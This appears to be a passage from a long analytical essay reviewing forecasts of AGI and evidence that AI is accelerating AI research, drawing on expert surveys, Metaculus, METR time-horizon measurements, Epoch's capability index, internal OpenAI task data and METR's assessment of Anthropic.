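- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens before 2100, experts put the median year at 2050 and superforecasters at 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

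Without the condition, these dates move later. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. But they suggest that the typical expert on the panel sees less than a one in five chance of AGI, as defined here, within a decade.

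The panel's question closest to the singularity is about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. It uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups considered level 8 the most likely. Among people who had also answered the question nine months earlier, both groups had moved up the scale, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

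For the first wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" may well be almost certain that the majority will choose something else. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. In a later survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress by 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

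### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and change it at any time, so its medians respond to news within days. It has two long-running questions about AGI, and both depend on a list of tests that a single system must pass.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used in an old chatbot competition | A two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose the machine |
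| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and a top-quarter score on a school mathematics exam | High marks on questions from many academic fields |
| Practical skill | Learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car, and solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Median on 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
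| Median on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Hadshar gives the 2022 medians, and the later ones come from Metaculus's own list of questions in July 2026, when about 1,800 people had forecast the weaker milestone and about 1,900 the stronger one. The stronger milestone moved about eight years closer, while the date for the weaker one barely moved, although AI improved enormously in between. Forecasters in 2022 may have already expected roughly the progress that followed. The date may also now depend on practical matters, because somebody has to run all the tests on one system, and one of them is playing Montezuma's Revenge, which no company needs its best model to do.

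The 2022 tournament included a question much like the stronger one, with the video game in place of the model car. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert 2046, while Metaculus users said 2040 for a version that also required a robot. Since the definitions are close and the forecasts date from the same day, most of the twenty-year gap between superforecasters and Metaculus users must come from differences between the two groups. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI may well expect it sooner than others do.

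None of the tests on either list involves AI research. A system could pass them all and still be unable to help design its successor, while a system that was superhuman at AI research but had no robot arm would fail the stronger list. The Metaculus dates therefore can't be used to estimate when Good's loop might start, or even to set an earliest or latest date for it.

### Who answers, and what they have seen

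About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, lilly objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This rules out some distortions, but they could compare researchers only by information they had on everyone invited, which didn't include their views on AI.

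The bias could also make the forecast dates too late. Portfolio reports that the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. These researchers see new models first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

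The problem of access may get worse. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they do, outside panels will have to forecast AI self-improvement from the models that companies choose to sell.

The newest survey of the field, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, came out 21 months later, so its respondents had not used any model released in 2025 or 2026. Given how earlier forecasts moved, the same researchers would probably give an earlier date today. The Cybernews poll is recent, and two-thirds of its respondents said that AGI already exists or will within five years. But it defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far easier standard than the AI Impacts one of doing every task better and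 more cheaply, so it can't show how far the AI Impacts date would have moved.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Some of these panels' shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median superforecaster had given this a 2.3% chance and the median AI specialist 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

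The superforecasters did badly on this question, since even odds would have given the result about 22 times as much probability as they did. But the tournament had 172 questions, and even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see a few 2% events happen among that many. People are also more likely to publicise a big miss than a success.

By May 2026, AI had come close to the level that experts on the standing panel expected at the end of the year. That spring, the institute asked for the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours according to METR, which produces this measure. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version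 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The longer forecast in the same survey may prove too late. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings. If each doubling took a full year, much longer than in the spring, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

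In 2025 the institute asked panellists how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In November, Alpöge and Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If it survives checking, and if a proof found together with a mathematician counts, the more doubtful group will have been too pessimistic about AI. The institute wrote in a 2026 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

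One could argue that the long-range dates should be earlier. Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics, and perhaps in software, probably expect AGI too late as well, since they base all these forecasts on the same picture of AI. The dates have also kept moving earlier, and people who repeatedly revise a forecast in the same direction usually gave too little weight to the evidence they had. On this view, the revisions won't stop at 2042 and 2050, and an outsider should already expect the next survey to give an earlier date.

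But the forecasters may have been wrong about benchmarks and right about everything else. Computers can check the answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks, so developers can train models on huge numbers of them. Much professional work can't be checked this way. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation in which AI improves most slowly. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% were sure that current methods are enough. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is needed can be wrong about every benchmark and still consistently forecast AGI for 2050.

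That defence is much stronger for forecasts of AGI than for forecasts of self-improvement. Writing code and running experiments on small models are a large part of AI research, and they are close to what the benchmarks measure. Faster-than-expected progress on benchmarks is therefore better evidence that an automated coder will arrive early than that machines will soon outdo every lawyer and teacher. Surveys that ask only about the broader milestones could stay roughly right even as AI takes over most AI research.

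The panel has also forecast how much AI will be used in ordinary work, a measure developers can't raise by training models on a test. Portfolio reports that its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. If the experts' forecast also proves too low, it will be much harder to argue that they underestimated progress only on benchmarks.

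## Extrapolating from benchmarks and task lengths

People who think AI will advance faster than the expert panels predict often cite a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which is easy to extend to tasks that take people a month or a year. It is much harder to know whether a model that could complete such long tasks could do AI research. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures from their own laboratories that help answer this question.

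### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, goes like this:

1. People with the right skills do each task while METR times them. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take from a few seconds to many hours.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
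3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, shaped like a stretched S. It can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

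Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. Those figures imply that k is about 0.53, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 30%. Even with a 14-hour horizon, the model fails one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour.

The 80% horizon is read from the curve, not measured separately. METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so solving more of the very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and lower its 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

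### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from these new measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, with METR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) |
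| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (0.5 to 1.8 hours) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4 hours) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on a newer suite |

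The January figures for recent models are somewhat high. METR corrected its curve-fitting in March, which lowered them by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This is probably why Todd's figure for Opus 4.6 is 14 hours and the table's is 12.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the year the trend line starts. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Most later estimates are near four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

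The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR changed its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models.

Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the slope of the trend would be the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people,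 it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### Beyond 16 hours

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The longest took about 30 hours, according to Todd. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. That is why its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with that suite,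 according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The report's title still describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If "about a work week" means 40 hours, the record rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, doubling every four months. That fits the earlier trend, though the two measurements come from different sets of tasks.

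Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks because automating AI research would take this kind of judgement. The results are strong evidence that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any 40-hour job.

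### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead tracks progress by combining 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd. Epoch's statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 166.

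The best score has risen faster since 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that it grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Growth on Anthropic's version has sped up more sharply.

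The index and the horizons show consistent trends. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points among models that METR has measured. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. But this isn't independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the five-point rule comes from METR's own data.

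A single score also hides large differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee splits the index by subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The software score is probably more relevant to how close AI is to doing AI research, but Astra's overall record comes from its mathematics score.

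### Extending the line

If a horizon is H hours today and doubles every D months, it reaches L hours after D × log₂(L/H) months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to a work-month (about 167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, and going from 12 hours to a work-year (2,000 hours) takes 7.4.

| Task length | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
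| Work-month (167 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

These dates depend on several assumptions:

- **The starting point is right.** At a four-month doubling time, the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 moves the work-month to October 2027, and the upper end moves it to July 2026, which has already passed.
- **The doubling time stays the same** for up to four more years.
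- **Half the attempts are enough.** On METR's chart the best 80% horizon in early 2026 was four hours, according to Naam. From there, a work-month is 5.4 doublings away, so at four months each an 80% success rate arrives early in 2028, about eight months after the 50% rate. Starting from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May for an early version of Mythos would add about six weeks.
- **Longer tasks are like METR's**, with a clear goal and an automatic score.
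- **Human time still measures difficulty.** METR can't time many people on a task that takes each of them a year, and in practice a company would give such a job to a team.
- **Nothing interrupts progress**, such as a long pause in training or a shortage of chips.

METR made the same calculation in 2025 and expected AI to reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). All three of the new dates are earlier. Even the slowest pace gives an earlier date because Opus 4.6 was already well above the old trend line. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the old pace implied a record of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Astra reached a work week, about double that, almost four months before the end of 2026, so the seven-month column looks too slow for at least the near future.

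None of these is a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need. After METR's first study, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study was little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, and was mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's later measurements have weakened the evidence against those forecasts, but they are still little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers.

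### Whether the pace will last

The most specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning. Developers began using it heavily in 2024 to train models on problems with checkable answers, and they could increase its computing power very quickly because they started with so little. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* concludes that the recent speed-up could be a one-time effect that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. An essay on the January data, also called *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the seven-month pace would return in 2026 or 2027.

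Doubling once more in four months would take the horizon from 40 hours in September 2026 to 80 hours in January 2027. If the slower pace returned then, the horizon would reach a work-month in August 2027, only three months later than in the table, and a work-year in September 2029, fourteen months later. As of METR's November update, which gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, the slowdown hadn't started.

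Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. Todd reports that many people expect this, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to use the same skills over several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that a junior programmer who handles a two-week job well can't automatically lead a project with a million lines of code. This seems right about people, who need years of experience to make that step, but a developer might be able to train that experience into a model much faster. So far METR's data fit an exponential trend well enough that they don't settle the disagreement.

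### Test tasks and real tasks

METR has always said its tasks are tidier than real work. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin collects the differences METR lists: a computer scores every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed very few people, drawn largely from its staff's contacts.

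Developers' training choices may make the problem worse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, many of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Companies train models on those skills for commercial reasons. One or two more successes on these tasks would noticeably raise a model's horizon, even if the model hadn't improved at anything else.

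Models do worse when people judge their work. Software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office and that none, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

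METR has also tested AI models on an open-ended research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. At their best, the models were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

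### The tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence comes from tasks that developers' own staff give to AI agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finished such tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

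That same month, Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared these figures with the public charts. Naam estimates that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Extrapolating from ECI scores and METR's data gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted, and concludes that the gap between the figures and the charts is widening.

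Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are usually new to the problem, while OpenAI estimates the human work needed for jobs its staff do every day. Naam accepts that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. The full factor of ten would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times could account for most of the rest. But ten is the top of the range, so a real shortfall probably remains.

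The claim that the gap is widening depends on the choice of 80%, and a rough calculation shows why. The calculation assumes typical lengths of three and six hours for OpenAI's two groups of tasks (more exactly, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and fits a curve of the kind METR uses through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
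| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are weaker than the 50% ones because they rest on only two points and lie well outside the data. But October's 80% horizon of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's estimate. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, which flattened the curve and held the 80% horizon down, as METR had warned could happen. The 50% horizon on tasks inside OpenAI grew nearly as fast as METR's. Naam is right that agents are still unreliable on short jobs, and this matters if nobody checks their work, but it is less convincing as evidence that progress is slow.

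OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they gave them harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement, but if they learned to choose tasks that agents do well, the rates overstate it.

One reply to critics such as Naam is that public scores lag behind what companies have. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that AI progress visibly speeds up only when unreleased models are counted. That is a good answer to someone who sees steady progress in public models, but it doesn't help much against Naam, because OpenAI's researchers presumably already use the company's best models. If those models would score higher than the public ones, the gap between scores and real work is even larger.

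An agent can save labour even on a task it fails to finish. Suppose a job takes a researcher four hours, an agent completes it alone 46% of the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. If failed attempts are worthless, the researcher spends an average of 2.7 hours, a saving of a third. If a failed attempt leaves half the job done, the average falls to 1.6 hours, a saving of 60%. OpenAI's staff seem to value the help. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

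The example assumes that half an hour is enough to find the mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take substantial effort to correct. METR says that estimating a speed-up from a time horizon is far from simple and requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking.

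### Saturated tests

AI models now solve benchmarks sooner than the benchmarks' makers expect. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The best score on the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath test rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

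Once models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The benchmarks that replace it tend to favour problems that are easy to score, because those are the quickest to write. Models could therefore score near 100% on every benchmark while improving slowly at work that nobody knows how to test.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because no model can have seen the answers in training. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such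 proofs could contain errors. They include a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced in November is also in Lean. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, thezvi reports. Anthropic has also announced a proof that VP is not equal to VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question, which the proof doesn't settle.

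| Result | Announced by | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | OpenAI | Lean, for many of them |
| A stronger bound related to the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Two mathematicians, and it has a proof that software can verify |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Anthropic | Lean, by Anthropic's account; thezvi names no outside mathematician |
| VP is not equal to VNP | Anthropic | thezvi names no one |

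In an earlier post, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi called the Riemann result a "claimed Lean proof", which is still the safer description. If Lean accepts a proof, the reasoning is almost certainly valid, but someone must check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the proof adds no assumptions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, so specialists should be able to check it much faster than they could read 76,000 lines.

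Even if all these proofs hold up, it is hard to place them on METR's scale. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so naively counting that time would give Claude a horizon of many lifetimes. Yet in the same month, METR's researchers had no use for any evaluation that a model designed. Task length can't explain this difference. A likelier explanation is that a model can use Lean to check immediately whether a step is valid, but has no quick way to find out whether an evaluation is worth running.

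Most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor still came from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, though one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher believed they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

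## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Good's loop requires AI to make the next AI arrive sooner, and a model could break benchmark records without doing that. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is happening, because most of the research happens inside a few companies that keep their methods secret. In autumn 2026, METR got an unusually close look at one of them, Anthropic, and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

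Research uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, while the pace of progress is how quickly the models they build improve. The uplift can be far larger than the change in pace, because a researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had already criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests of the model, but thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked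 the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could take over the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines that possibility. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

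Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and records of how much more efficient its training methods had become. According to thezvi, METR also saw Anthropic's headcounts, the volume of code that staff and agents produced, and its spending on running agents. METR interviewed about fifteen staff, but the interviews excluded some sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR's conclusions therefore rest on Anthropic's records and on what its staff said.

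### A steeper line

The main figure METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change. The earlier rate is close to the one Epoch found for the best public models, though the two scales may not match exactly.

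Anyone who looked only at released models could have missed the change. METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. To place them on the same timeline as public models, METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

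As thezvi concedes, one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced Mythos and then continued at its old pace. A company can get a jump by training a much larger model once, but if AI is speeding up the research itself, the slope should rise and stay higher. dprkay, a forum commenter who had Claude redraw METR's chart, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data fairly well. This rough check by eye suggests that part of the 1.9 could come from the jump.

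METR's confidence interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the assumption researchers must make about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed when they build the index. More than one assumption is reasonable, and the choice affects how much difficulty each point represents. Suppose a company's best model scores 130, then 145 a year later, then 174 a year after that. The annual gain has risen from 15 points to 29, but if a point above 145 represents half as much added difficulty as a point below it, the pace has hardly changed. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative assumptions, and that METR found most of them fit the data about equally well.

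When METR included models from every developer rather than only Anthropic's, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making its later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the figure from its own models could be more reliable.

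| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI scores of Anthropic's models |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | AECI under other assumptions |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 times | Models from every company |
| dprkay's refit | 1.63 times, after a jump at Mythos | METR's published chart |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones |
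| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Benchmarks, internal data and interviews |

Most of the METR staff on the project chose a figure of about two. They limited it to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marker can check whether the answer is right, and were less sure about broader work. Only one of the published estimates is close to two, and METR could get well below it with other reasonable assumptions. METR's confidence must therefore depend partly on the redacted evidence.

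METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

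A company can improve its models faster by buying more chips, hiring more people or having a good idea. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The company uses more compute every year, but that growth hasn't sped up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

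The staff disagreed about what caused the acceleration. Brinsa reports that one researcher said coding up an idea could once take two days, so colleagues left some experiments untried, but with AI they now test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

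The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and without it the pace would be 1.2. If the pace actually rose only to 1.3, AI added 0.24. The 80% figure is therefore consistent with AI having either transformed Anthropic's research or helped it moderately.

AI progress has sped up before for another reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four had clearly accelerated, and Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, so faster progress on a capability measure doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the inventing. Reasoning models are a poor explanation for a further speed-up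 after October 2025, because METR's earlier period already includes many of them, but some newer idea could have had the same effect.

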